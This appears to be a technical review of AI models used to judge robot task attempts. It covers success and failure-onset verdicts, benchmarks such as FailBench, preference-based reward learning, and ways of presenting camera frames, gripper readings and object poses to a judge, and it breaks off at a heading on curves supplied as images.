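# Camera frames combined with robot state data as evidence for AI judges of robot behaviour

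## What does a robot trajectory judge receive, and what does it decide?

A robot trajectory judge is an AI model that reads the record of one robot attempt at a task and returns a verdict on it. The model is either a language model, which reads text, or a vision-language model (VLM), which also accepts images or video. Laboratories want such judges because robots produce more attempts than people can comfortably watch. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) puts the number of attempts in a single learning experiment at hundreds or thousands, and each one must be checked for success.

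A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, a sequence of observations and actions with one pair per time step. *DROID* (2024), a large collection of recordings of robot arms handling objects, stores 15 time steps per second. Each step holds images from three stereo cameras, along with the positions and velocities of seven joints, the pose (position and orientation) and velocity of the robot's hand, and the position and velocity of its gripper. Roboticists call these readings of the robot's own body proprioception. A 12-second attempt comes to 180 steps, 540 stereo image pairs and about 5,000 numbers.

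Many judges receive only a small part of this data. The following two receive camera frames but no joint readings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a very simple judge, a VLM that receives the task instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. The model scores "true" and "false" as possible answers, and a short formula turns the two scores into a probability of success. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on video models that simulate robots, sends 32 frames to OpenAI's GPT-5 and asks for a success flag, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

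*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and describes them all as mappings from a context and a candidate behaviour to a score. The designer of a judge therefore has to choose what to give it as input and what to ask it for.

### Four verdicts on one dropped mug

In an invented example, a robot arm is instructed to "place the mug upright on the tray". The gripper closes on the mug's handle at 4.2 seconds, and the arm lifts the mug and carries it over the tray. At 8.6 seconds the gripper opens while the base of the mug is still 9 centimetres above the tray. The mug falls and comes to rest on its side. The arm still lowers the empty gripper to the tray, backs off, and stops at 12 seconds.

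Judges are most often asked to decide whether an attempt succeeded or failed. Under Chen's rule, the robot must have completed the instruction by the end of the attempt, so a dropped object, a wrong placement and an unfinished job all count as failures, and the mug attempt fails. Some judges return a grade instead, such as the progress score from 1 to 5 in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026).

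A judge can also identify when an attempt went wrong. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines failure onset as the earliest moment at which a failed attempt leaves a course that could still have ended well. For the mug, onset is at 8.6 seconds, when the gripper opens, rather than later, when a viewer can see the mug on its side. In a real recording from the paper, the gripper lets go at 13.7 seconds while the scene still looks normal, and the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. Onset can only be determined in hindsight, because if the arm had picked the mug up again and set it down properly, the drop would count as a recovered mistake and the attempt would have no onset. When a robot simply gets stuck, onset is placed, largely by convention, at the moment a time limit runs out.

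Then there is the type of failure, with an explanation. Dong and colleagues use ten types:

- wrong sequence, wrong object, wrong gripper and wrong placement
- closing, opening, translation and orientation errors
- avoidable and unavoidable interventions

The boundaries between categories are finer than the names suggest. Under one lesson that their system generated from labelled examples, accidentally opening the gripper in mid-transport counts as a "closing error", so the mug attempt would probably count as one too. The explanation is free text. In a sample answer from *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), a system that summarises robot sensor data for a language model, the robot drops a pot at 0:36 and then tries to put it on a burner at 0:44.

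The last kind of verdict is a preference label, which marks one of two trajectories as better or records that neither clearly is. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares single images instead of whole trajectories, using two queries. In the first, the VLM describes and compares the images in its own words; in the second, it turns that text into a label. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares whole trajectories, using a language model to read the states and actions as text and a VLM to read selected frames. A single model can also return several kinds of verdict. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that returns progress and success for every frame, and a preference when it receives two videos.

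### Scoring the judge

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a success judge. If 80 of 100 attempts succeeded, a judge that always answers "success" is right 80 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of failures that it rejects (its specificity). The judge that always answers "success" accepts all 80 successes and rejects none of the 20 failures, so it scores (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, the same as coin-flipping. A judge that accepts 72 of the 80 successes and rejects 12 of the 20 failures has a plain accuracy of 84 percent, only slightly better than the first judge's, but a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75. Navasardyan and colleagues use balanced accuracy because their sources differ in how many failures they contain.

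Times and grades need a measure of distance. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |predicted value − true value|

Here N is the number of attempts. Lee and colleagues apply MAE to progress scores, where a value below 1 means that the judge's scores are off by less than one grade on average. For failure onset, MAE is measured in seconds. If a judge dates the mug failure to 9.3 seconds, its error is 0.7 seconds. With errors of 0.2 and 3.0 seconds on two other attempts, its MAE is 1.3 seconds, mostly because of the 3.0-second error. Dong and colleagues average only over failures that the judge recognised as failures. Onset error therefore means little without the detection rate, because a judge that overlooks the hard cases is not scored on their timing.

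### What people do with the verdicts

A judge's verdict can serve as a reward, the number that a reinforcement learning algorithm is designed to maximise as it adjusts a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions). Lee and colleagues describe the alternatives as having people label every attempt by hand, or using reward formulas that engineers write and tune at length and that break easily. A second use is data filtering, which keeps the good attempts to train the next policy and discards the rest. A third is policy evaluation, where a laboratory counts successes to decide which of two policies is better. *OSCAR* uses GPT-5 for this in place of a human evaluator. Navasardyan and colleagues add a fourth use, the retry trigger, where a verdict of failure makes the robot try again.

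The same mistake by a judge does different harm in each job. In filtering, Wan and colleagues note, a failure that passes as a success becomes training material. In ranking, a mistake leads a team to ship the wrong version of the policy. Mistakes do the most harm in rewards, because training in effect searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the judge scores highly by mistake. If the judge accepts a toppled mug as "on the tray", a policy can learn to drop mugs and still earn high rewards.

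Finally, a judge can replace some or all of the people who would otherwise supply preference labels. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to label most pairs and sends only the uncertain ones to a more trusted but more expensive source.

### From preference labels to a reward

A preference label covers a pair of trajectories, but a learning algorithm needs a number for each step. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, apply it to short clips of behaviour. A neural network assigns a reward to every step. Write R(A) for the sum of those rewards over trajectory A, and R(B) for the sum over B. The predicted probability that a rater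 prefers A is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose the robot sets the mug down properly in attempt A and drops it in attempt B. The half-trained network gives both attempts 0.3 for the grasp and 0.4 for the carry, but for the release it gives A 0.8 and B −0.2. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the formula predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73.

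Training compares this forecast with the label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer, so the penalty is 0.31 if A is labelled better and 1.31 if B is. When A is labelled better, adjusting the network to reduce the penalty raises R(A) and lowers R(B). Once the gap between the sums has grown from 1 to 3, the forecast for A reaches 0.95. The forecast depends only on this gap. Because the label covers the whole attempt and doesn't locate the fault, the network needs many comparisons to learn that the release was the problem and the grasp was fine.

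When a rater calls two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between them; when the rater cannot compare them, they drop the pair. *RL-VLM-F* uses a single "no difference" label for both cases and drops all those pairs. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a human rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the 0.73 forecast to 0.71 and caps every forecast at 0.95. This assumption suits occasional lapses of attention, but it helps much less with an AI judge that makes the same mistake every time, because the reward network learns a consistent mistake as if it were a real preference.

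### Five records of the same attempt

Everything so far could run on images alone. But a laboratory usually has, or can make, other records of the same attempt. For the mug they might look like this:

| Input | Sample | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | 8.0 s: closed gripper holding a mug above a tray. 9.3 s: open gripper above a mug on its side | Camera |
| Joint and gripper readings | Seven joint angles at 8.53 s: 0.12, 0.48, −0.05, −1.94, 0.03, 2.41, 0.80 radians. Gripper opening: 14 mm at 8.53 s, 16 mm at 8.60 s, 26 mm at 8.67 s | Sensors in the robot |
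| Object poses | Mug centre: height 0.16 m, tilt 2° at 8.5 s; height 0.06 m, tilt 90° at 9.3 s | Simulator, or an estimate from images |
| Scene graph | 8.0 s: mug inside gripper, mug above tray. 9.3 s: mug on top of tray | Mostly computed from images |
| Event log | 4.2 s gripper closed; 4.9 s mug lifted; 8.6 s gripper opened; 12.0 s attempt ended | Mixed |

A scene graph lists objects and the relations between them, and an event log is a time-stamped list of events. Ten evenly spaced frames over 12 seconds are 1.33 seconds apart, so the gripper's release falls between two of them, while the gripper readings time it to within a fifteenth of a second. Somebody still has to convert the readings into a form that a language model can use.

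### Measured, simulated, or computed from the pictures

The last column of the table matters more than the format of the data. Joint encoders measure how far each joint has turned, and a similar sensor measures the gripper's opening. These sensors record independently of the camera, so they still work in the dark or when the mug hides the fingers.

A simulator has to compute where every object is in order to run, so it can also provide the mug's exact position and tilt, which a perception system on a real robot can only estimate. Researchers call such values privileged state. Liang and colleagues point out that they are often unavailable or hard to obtain on real robots, so a judge that depends on them may not work outside the simulator.

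Most scene graphs are built from colour and depth images. In *REFLECT*, a detector finds the objects in a colour image, and a matching depth image gives their positions in three dimensions. Geometric rules then assign relations between the objects from a list of eight: inside, on top of, left, right, above, below, occluding and near. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also starts from colour and depth images, but it updates one graph as the scene changes, whereas *REFLECT* builds a new one each time.

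Suppose two attempts produce identical images, but in the first the gripper holds the mug's handle firmly, and in the second the fingers have begun to open behind the mug, out of sight. The pipeline computes the same graph for both, so a judge cannot use the graph to tell them apart. The gripper sensor would show the difference, reading 14 millimetres in the first attempt and 16 in the second, and so would a simulator's records. The detector adds general knowledge of what mugs look like, but no further information about this mug.

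Such a graph can still help, because a VLM can miss something plainly visible in the picture and a line of text may draw its attention there. The graph can also lose information. "Mug on top of tray" describes both an upright mug and a toppled one, and none of the eight relations distinguishes them. A wrong line can also do harm, because some models tend to rely on text more than on pictures.

The argument holds only when the graph is compared with the images that went into the pipeline. If the software processed all 180 steps, including depth, and the judge receives ten colour frames, the graph may well contain facts missing from those frames. More frames or the depth images could have supplied the same facts.

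Labels can also mislead here, because a graph or log may mix image-derived data with data from other sources. *REFLECT* infers the relation "inside robot gripper" partly from the gripper's own state, so its otherwise image-derived graph includes a measurement. In its simulated tests, *REFLECT* takes object detections and object states directly from the simulator, so the graph looks just like a real-world one but relies on privileged state. Event logs mix sources by nature, since "gripper opened" can come from a sensor and "mug lifted" from a detector. If a judge improves when a purely image-derived graph is added to its source images, it has interpreted those images better, whereas an improvement from gripper readings may come from information the images never contained.

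## What can a judge not tell from camera frames alone?

Gripper readings and event logs are worth adding only if they make a judge more accurate than it is with images alone. The broadest measurement of image-only judging is FailBench (Navasardyan et al., September 2026), which contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 using real robots and two using simulation. Each attempt comes with an instruction, images, and the success or failure label from its original source.

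About three quarters of the 1,176 failures happened by accident while a policy or a human operator was trying to do the task. Most older benchmarks rely on failures that were staged or made by editing successful recordings, and a judge can do well on those by recognising traces of the staging or editing. The team also inspected roughly a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

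The study tested 13 judges: six general-purpose models, two models trained for general robot work, and five trained to detect robot failures. Models that accept video received the clip, and the others received 32 evenly spaced frames. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, or about one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, only 0.01 more than Gemini 3 Flash alone, and required running three models instead of one.

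The five specialists scored between 0.50 and 0.63, each below the general model it started from, by margins that ranged from small to large. The published score for one of them, RoboFAC-7B, can mislead because its test set is mostly failures. Its reported plain accuracy is 80.6 percent on 960 failures and 244 successes, but a judge that always answers "failure" would get 79.7 percent. On FailBench's balanced sample of the same recordings, RoboFAC-7B caught all 30 failures but accepted only 2 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

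### Where pictures are enough

The averages hide a wide spread between sources. These five cover most of the range:

| Source | Attempts | Content | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Mean of 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | 60 | Staged grasping and positioning errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | 80 | Moving items from bin to bin | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail | 139 | Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
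| RH20T | 300 | 15 kinds of manipulation skill | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | 124 | Fitting parts on an assembly board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the evidence each verdict requires. Judges score almost perfectly when an object's movement shows the outcome, but close to chance when the outcome depends on physical contact. No model scored above 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, the contact-rich assembly source.

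The scores were measured, but the explanation for them comes from an informal reading of the errors. The team didn't label every attempt by the kind of evidence it needed, and they offer another possible reason for the poor REASSEMBLE scores: a judge may need to know that particular assembly board. PhAIL is unusual in that 61 of its 67 failures are timeouts. The 0.60 score is also not a hard ceiling. With only 124 attempts, one standard error is about four points, and Gemma reached 0.61 on the same uncropped clips in a later run. The paper reports no score for people watching these clips, so we don't know how much of the missing accuracy could have been recovered from the frames alone.

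### Four ways to lose the evidence

A gripper usually blocks the camera's view of the place where it touches an object. In one UR5-Fail attempt, the robot was supposed to put grapes in a box, but its jaws never closed. From one camera the grapes appear to sit between the jaws, while two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views but answered "success", so it failed to use the evidence from the extra cameras. If the contact were inside a socket, no camera angle would show it.

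Even when the decisive spot is in view, it can be tiny. In a view of the whole workspace, the area that shows whether a peg is seated may cover only a few dozen pixels. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra plug in 15 types of connector and counted a success only when the connector reached its mechanical limit, because looking seated on camera wasn't enough. Astra completed 136 of 150 insertions with vision, force and touch, but it was controlling the robot, so the figure doesn't measure its accuracy as a judge. Force is also ambiguous, since a sudden rise can mean that the plug has reached the bottom of the socket or that it has hit the rim. Telling these apart takes knowledge of the task and usually a picture.

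Camera frames can also miss brief changes in contact, which can happen within tens of milliseconds. Even 32 evenly spaced frames of the 12-second mug attempt are 0.4 seconds apart. Such gaps do the most harm when a judge has to tell when a failure happened. They matter less for a plain success verdict, because most failures leave a lasting result. Two FailBench sources consist of only a start and an end frame per camera, and Gemini scored 0.84 and 0.79 on them. Having only the end frame is worse. Chen tested a judge on robots and laboratories absent from its robot training, and its AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when it saw only the final image.

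Force may leave almost no visible trace. A fridge door and a cabinet door can swing along the same path but need very different pulls. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, tested whether 13 vision models capture such differences. They took recordings that pair video with force-sensor readings, left the models unchanged, and trained a very small readout on the models' internal features. The readout scores every image patch with one linear formula and takes the highest score as the predicted force. This detected when contact happened for most models. With a camera on the gripper, the best model at predicting the amount of force, a video model called V-JEPA, explained at most 17 percent of the variation during contact. From the human operator's viewpoint, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average force.

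A readout this simple shows what is easy to extract from a model's features, but it can't prove that the pixels contain nothing more. When Tristram and colleagues trained V-JEPA on force labels, it followed changes in force better, including on a second dataset, so the video held some evidence that ordinary training had left unused. Surprisingly, training on robot data gave no reliable improvement.

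The information missing from camera frames matters more for some tasks than for others. A judge can see whether a mug is upright on a tray without knowing how hard the gripper squeezed it. But when the task is to seat a connector, success depends on contact, which the frames may not show.

### Unclear evidence tends to become "success"

A judge usually has to answer even when it lacks the decisive evidence. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B and found that the model often identified the doubtful point and then called the attempt a success. In one recording, it considered whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its mouth, and passed the attempt without settling the question. In another, the robot dropped an apple about 63 seconds in and the bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

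Longer reasoning didn't prevent this bias. Gemma's wrong answers came with 1,868 characters of reasoning on average, compared with 1,464 for its right ones, though harder cases may simply lead to more text. The evidence for the bias comes mainly from one model's traces, and not every model shares it. RoboFAC-7B and another specialist model lean heavily the other way. Where the bias occurs, failures are counted as successes in rewards and training data.

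### Better pictures without new sensors

One experiment in the FailBench paper complicates every later claim about added data. Navasardyan and colleagues first gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked for a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. The prompt didn't include the outcome. The software then cropped the fixed-camera images to that rectangle, kept the images from wrist and other moving cameras uncropped, and passed everything to Gemini again for the usual verdict.

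Cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a split that would arise by chance about 15 times in 10,000. Accuracy improved most where the scene was wide and the important object small, rising from 0.693 to 0.800 on one simulated source. It fell on three two-class sources. Gains on single sources may be somewhat unreliable, because Gemini's score on uncropped RH20T was 0.60 in one part of the paper and 0.655 in another, probably due to different decoding settings.

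Why would removing part of a picture help? The team tried variations with Gemini choosing the rectangle and Gemma judging:

| Images given to Gemma | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.768 |
| Full frame, blacked out outside the rectangle | 0.784 |
| Cropped to the rectangle | 0.787 |
| Cropped, then enlarged to the original size | 0.774 |

Blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping, even though it adds no detail to the important region. Most of cropping's benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions. Contact remained hard to judge, and cropping raised Gemini's score on REASSEMBLE only from 0.567 to 0.591.

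Any gain from structured data could come from directing the judge's attention rather than from the added information. The line "gripper opened at 8.6 s, mug 9 cm above tray" gives a judge two measurements, but it also directs the judge to the gripper and the mug. Cropping the frames directs attention while removing information, and it improved the judge by more than two points. If an event log improves a judge by two or three points over full frames, the log may have helped only by showing the judge where to look.

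Training on images can have a much larger effect. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could judge progress and failure in simulated kitchen tasks. General-purpose models did well on frames far apart in time but badly on frames close together, where little visibly changes. Gemini 3 averaged 0.547, where chance is 0.50. A model trained on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same policy reached 0.936, so the frames did contain the decisive differences, and Gemini 3 missed most of them. It is doubtful that such training carries over to other robots, given the specialist models' results on FailBench.

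### Do the newest models close the gap?

The strongest models in FailBench are Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Chen reports results for three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each given four frames from one camera. Astra's balanced accuracy was 0.933 on 268 runs of a low-cost arm called the SO-101. These runs come from ArmnetBench, a collection that FailBench also draws on. On FailBench's sample from that collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 4 scored 0.78. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two papers drew different samples and FailBench used only one of the seven policies. Still, a gap of at least 0.15 suggests that 0.77 is an outdated estimate of what a judge can do with images alone.

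Astra and Sol both reached 96.3 percent on 80 of those runs, in which the robot unclipped a cable or put a ring on a peg. Tasks that involve contact can evidently be easy to judge when the parts are large and in plain view.

The remaining results are harder to interpret. On 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots, Astra's AUROC was about 0.86. On 135 of 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly, Opus was right 94.1 percent of the time and Astra and Sol 92.6 percent. Chen left the other 65 out of the scores because the person who labelled them couldn't make a clear call. Those clips are almost a third of the sample, and plausibly the ones where a gripper or force reading would be most useful. Neither paper tests a GPT-6 or Claude model on REASSEMBLE, so the old figure of 0.60 is still the benchmark for small parts and hidden contact.

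### What touch adds

The best evidence that contact signals contain information missing from camera images comes from *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model trained on touch. Sensors on the robot's two fingers record how their surfaces deform, and a small network predicts task progress from up to 16 moments of this record. In training, the target rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and stays at 0 throughout a failed one. The network receives no images or instruction and must be trained separately for each task, so TaRL can't show whether a general VLM prompted for a verdict could interpret the same readings.

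Wu and colleagues compared a touch-based reward model with ReWiND, a reward model of the same design that uses video. On a successful gear-assembly run, the video reward climbed quickly, then stopped rising once the gripper reached the gear. The touch reward kept growing until the gear was in place. They plot only one run, but it is consistent with the general problem that camera frames add little information at the moment of contact. The touch model relies on the pattern of contact over time rather than the absolute force, because the software divides each recording by its own largest deformation.

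In simulated training, touch as an extra reward raised success at threading a nut from 34 to 56 percent. Adding touch to the video reward sped up learning on three assembly tasks and substantially raised final success on peg insertion. On a real robot, success at picking up a cube rose from 37 to 97 percent, but this result is the least informative about touch because the comparison policy got only a pass or fail label from a person at the end of each attempt. TaRL added both touch and step-by-step feedback, so a video reward might have achieved part of the gain.

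On nut threading, a simpler hand-written rule that rewarded the robot whenever its touch sensors detected a grasp trained it more slowly than TaRL did. Once the robot holds the nut, "object grasped" stays true whether the threading goes well or badly. An event log that records contact only in entries like this would have the same weakness.

### What trained judges accept

Most trained judges couldn't use contact data even if a laboratory had it:

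| Judge | Input | Output | Newest general models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, Lee and colleagues | Video, instruction | Progress from 1 to 5 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Robometer, Liang and colleagues | Eight frames per video, instruction | Progress, success, preference | GPT-5 mini |
| ARMOR, Qi and colleagues | Video, text prompt, its own earlier answers | Verdict, explanation | Claude 3.7 |

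None of the three accepts joint angles, gripper readings or forces. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, which gives a verdict and an explanation, then rereads and revises both over several rounds. It reached 99 percent plain accuracy on one set of simulated failures but 73 percent on recordings from a real warehouse. The success and failure labels for the warehouse recordings came from system logs, which ARMOR does not receive as input.

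RoboReward has the lowest average error of 22 models on its own test, at 0.67 grades against 0.81 for GPT-5. On FailBench it scored 0.62, below the 0.68 of the general model it was built on. Training it as a judge did not make it a stronger image-only baseline on another group's robot.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can overlook failures caused by contact forces or an unstable grasp until something visible happens, and Qi and colleagues list force sensing and proprioception as future work. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues used neither in the benchmark, although REFLECT had used sound in 2023. FailBench therefore can't show whether the contact signals in some of those recordings would help judges on the hardest attempts.

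## How are joint readings and object positions written for a language model?

A language model can take in a gripper's readings as text, as a picture, or through an extra component trained for the purpose. Text is the simplest choice, and engineers call the conversion serialization. The format determines which facts reach the judge and how much arithmetic it has to do. Here is the quarter-second in which the mug falls, with heights in metres above the workbench and the tray's surface at 0.02:

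| Time (s) | Gripper opening (mm) | Hand height (m) | Height of mug's centre (m) | Mug tilt (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.53 | 14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 8.60 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 8.67 | 26 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 8.73 | 36 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 8.80 | 46 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 24 |

### Rows and lists of numbers

A table like this, with one row per time step, loses very little if its labels are complete. Without the words "above the workbench", a height of 0.16 could be 16 centimetres above the bench, the floor or the robot's base. Roboticists call the chosen origin and axes a reference frame, and a single record can mix several. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a simulated kitchen robot whose state has 16 values, including the hand's position relative to the robot's base and the base's position relative to the room.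 A judge that compares that hand position directly with a cup's position in the room will get a meaningless distance.

Joint angles are even harder to interpret. The seven angles at 8.53 seconds (0.12, 0.48, −0.05 and so on) determine where the hand is, but calculating its position requires the length of every arm segment and seven successive rotations for each row. The three prompts described below all give the hand's position instead.

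Rounding shortens the text but loses precision. Zhao and colleagues sort each value into one of 256 bins before writing it out. If the bins span one metre, each is about 4 millimetres wide, which is fine enough to follow a falling mug but too coarse to show that a plug is 2 millimetres short of fully inserted.

The same data can also be written as one list per quantity:

    gripper_mm: 14, 16, 26, 36, 46
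    mug_height_m: 0.16, 0.16, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07

A jump within one list is now easy to spot, but relating two lists is harder. To find the mug's height at the moment of release, the model has to count to the same entry in both lists, and with 180 entries it can easily be off by one or two. The timing is also lost unless the times have their own list.

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RL-SaLLM-F, a method in which GPT-4o-mini compares two attempts at a simulated task, such as pressing a button. Each attempt is cut to ten steps and written as two lists, one of the robot hand's positions and one of the object's, in x, y and z coordinates with four decimals. The target position appears once. The model writes an analysis, then answers 1 or 2 for the better attempt, or 0 if it is unsure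 or sees no significant difference. The prompt gives no units or timestamps and doesn't specify which axis points up. It describes all coordinates as between 0 and 1, although the published example includes a hand position with x = −0.0567.

In that example both attempts fail, and the model ranks the second higher. This choice is defensible, because the hand drifts away from the object in the first attempt, from a distance of 0.36 to 0.39, and moves slightly closer in the second, from 0.51 to 0.49. The written reasoning is much weaker. It marks down the first attempt because the hand's x-coordinates are "well below" the object's, but that gap is never more than 0.09, and it doesn't mention an x gap of 0.36 in the second attempt. It also describes the first hand as "far from both" object and target, although that hand is closer to the object throughout than the hand in the second attempt.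 The reply compares coordinates one at a time and never calculates a distance, although a hand can have a lower coordinate on one axis and still be close to the object.

Over a whole training run on the button task, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the simulator's reward only 58.2 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 64.8 percent when Tu and colleagues asked each question twice, reversing the order of the attempts the second time, and discarded pairs with inconsistent answers. In the full method, the model also writes improved, imaginary trajectories as extra training data for the reward network. Agreement then reached 72.3 percent, with 36.7 percent of pairs discarded. This last gain probably came from a better policy producing attempts that were easier to tell apart, rather than from the model reading numbers better. Adding a worked example to the prompt left agreement almost unchanged, at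 71.8 percent.

These figures may somewhat understate the model's ability, because the simulator's reward nearly always scores one attempt higher than the other, even when both are failures that a person would call equally bad. Tu and colleagues tested only one way of writing the positions, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors came from the format.

### Positions relative to named objects

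Software can do the subtraction before the data reaches the judge. For the mug, the height of its base above the tray becomes 0.09, 0.09, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.00 metres. The judge then has no arithmetic to do and no mixed reference frames to reconcile. However, these values don't show which object moved, since the gap would shrink in the same way if someone raised the tray. Signs can also be ambiguous. A value of −0.09 in a field called "mug_tray_z" could mean that the mug is below the tray or that the tray is below the mug, whereas "mug_above_tray_m: 0.09" is clear.

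*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) leaves the subtraction to the model and gives it written instructions for doing it. A robot carries a coffee cup past a person and a laptop, and a user demonstrates a route with a vague comment such as "Stay away". GPT-5 has to work out what the robot should stay away from. It receives the demonstration as 21 time steps of 19 values each (399 numbers), along with the shortest route for comparison. Of the 19 values, three give the hand's position, nine its orientation, and seven the positions of the person, laptop and table. Those seven never change during an attempt, so one line could have replaced more than a third of the numbers.

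The prompt includes instructions to track the hand's movement relative to each object, and to use horizontal distance for something bulky like a person. In one example, the command is "Stay away" and the path runs high above the table and directly over the laptop. In the prompt, distance from the table means height and distance from the laptop means horizontal distance, so the only correct answer is "Stay away from the table". GPT-5 recovered the intended command in 76.4 percent of cases, averaged over five rounds of queries about six preferences. There was no test without the instructions, so we don't know how much they helped. The task was to interpret a user's wishes, and a model that does this well may still judge success poorly.

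The nine orientation values illustrate the problem of confused axes. They form a rotation matrix, in which each entry measures how closely one axis of the hand lines up with one axis of the room. Only the entry comparing the hand's x-axis with the room's vertical shows whether the cup is upright. In a separate prompt, Hwang and colleagues explain this convention to GPT-4o and ask which of the 19 values matter for a given command. When the command was clear, the model selected every relevant value, but about one in five of its selections was irrelevant.

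This format would have a more serious fault for a judge of the mug attempt, because the matrix describes the hand and none of the 19 values describes the mug. While the gripper holds the mug, the hand's tilt is a good substitute for the mug's. After 8.6 seconds, the mug is on its side but the hand is still level, so the values would still match an upright carry.

### Sentences written by fixed rules

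A program can also turn the readings into sentences: "At 8.53 s the gripper is closed on the mug, 9 cm above the tray. At 8.67 s the gripper is open. At 8.80 s the mug is on the tray and tilting." ProTracer gives its judge descriptions of this kind, which are called sensor narratives. The model no longer has to interpret numbers, but it depends on thresholds that somebody else chose. If "open" means more than 20 millimetres, the sentences put the release at 8.67 seconds, which is close enough. If it means more than 40 millimetres, they put the release at 8.80 seconds, after the mug has hit the tray, and so describe a mug that fell out of a closed gripper.

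*LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of sentences and numbers, but it tests robot steering, not judging. A person controls a robot arm with a joystick that moves in only two dimensions, so each joystick direction has to control different movements at different times. When the person pauses, GPT-4o predicts which movements they will need next. If the prediction is wrong, the person switches by hand, so more manual switches indicate worse predictions.

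The prompt gives the robot's own pose in numbers, rounded to 5 centimetres and 15 degrees because finer steps worked less reliably. It describes object positions with phrases such as "to the left of the robot arm" or "below the robot arm". For the ablation, Tao and colleagues replaced these phrases with relative numbers. One researcher ran each version five times on a water-pouring task, with three trials per run. With phrases, the average number of manual switches fell from 7.2 in the first trial to 3.4 in the third, as the system learned from corrections. The numeric version needed more switches than any other version in all three trials, although the paper shows its averages only in a bar chart.

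The result is consistent, but it comes from a very small test with a single operator. The test may also favour phrases more than a judging task would. If the bottle is "to the left of the robot arm", the phrase almost gives the answer, "move left". A judge of the mug attempt needs to know how far above the tray the mug was, and "above" could describe either a gentle placement from 1 centimetre or a drop from 9 centimetres.

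The published LAMS prompts also show how rules can produce false sentences. The software writes "The robot arm is holding the object" whenever an object is within 5 centimetres and 15 degrees of the hand on every axis. In one example, the prompt therefore states that the arm is holding a bottle cap, although another line lists the gripper as open. Under the same rule, the mug's handle would still be described as held at 8.67 seconds, when it has dropped about a centimetre and the gripper is already letting go.

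Rotation was also a problem. In a study with ten users, LAMS chose the right control for 80 percent of the pitch movements users needed, but only 40 percent for yaw and 50 percent for roll. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of describing rotation in three dimensions. A bug in the template may have contributed, because its sentence about yaw compares yaw with "the robot arm's roll orientation". A template mistake is repeated in the text the judge receives for every attempt, and it is easy to overlook when the text is fluent.

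### A curve supplied as an image

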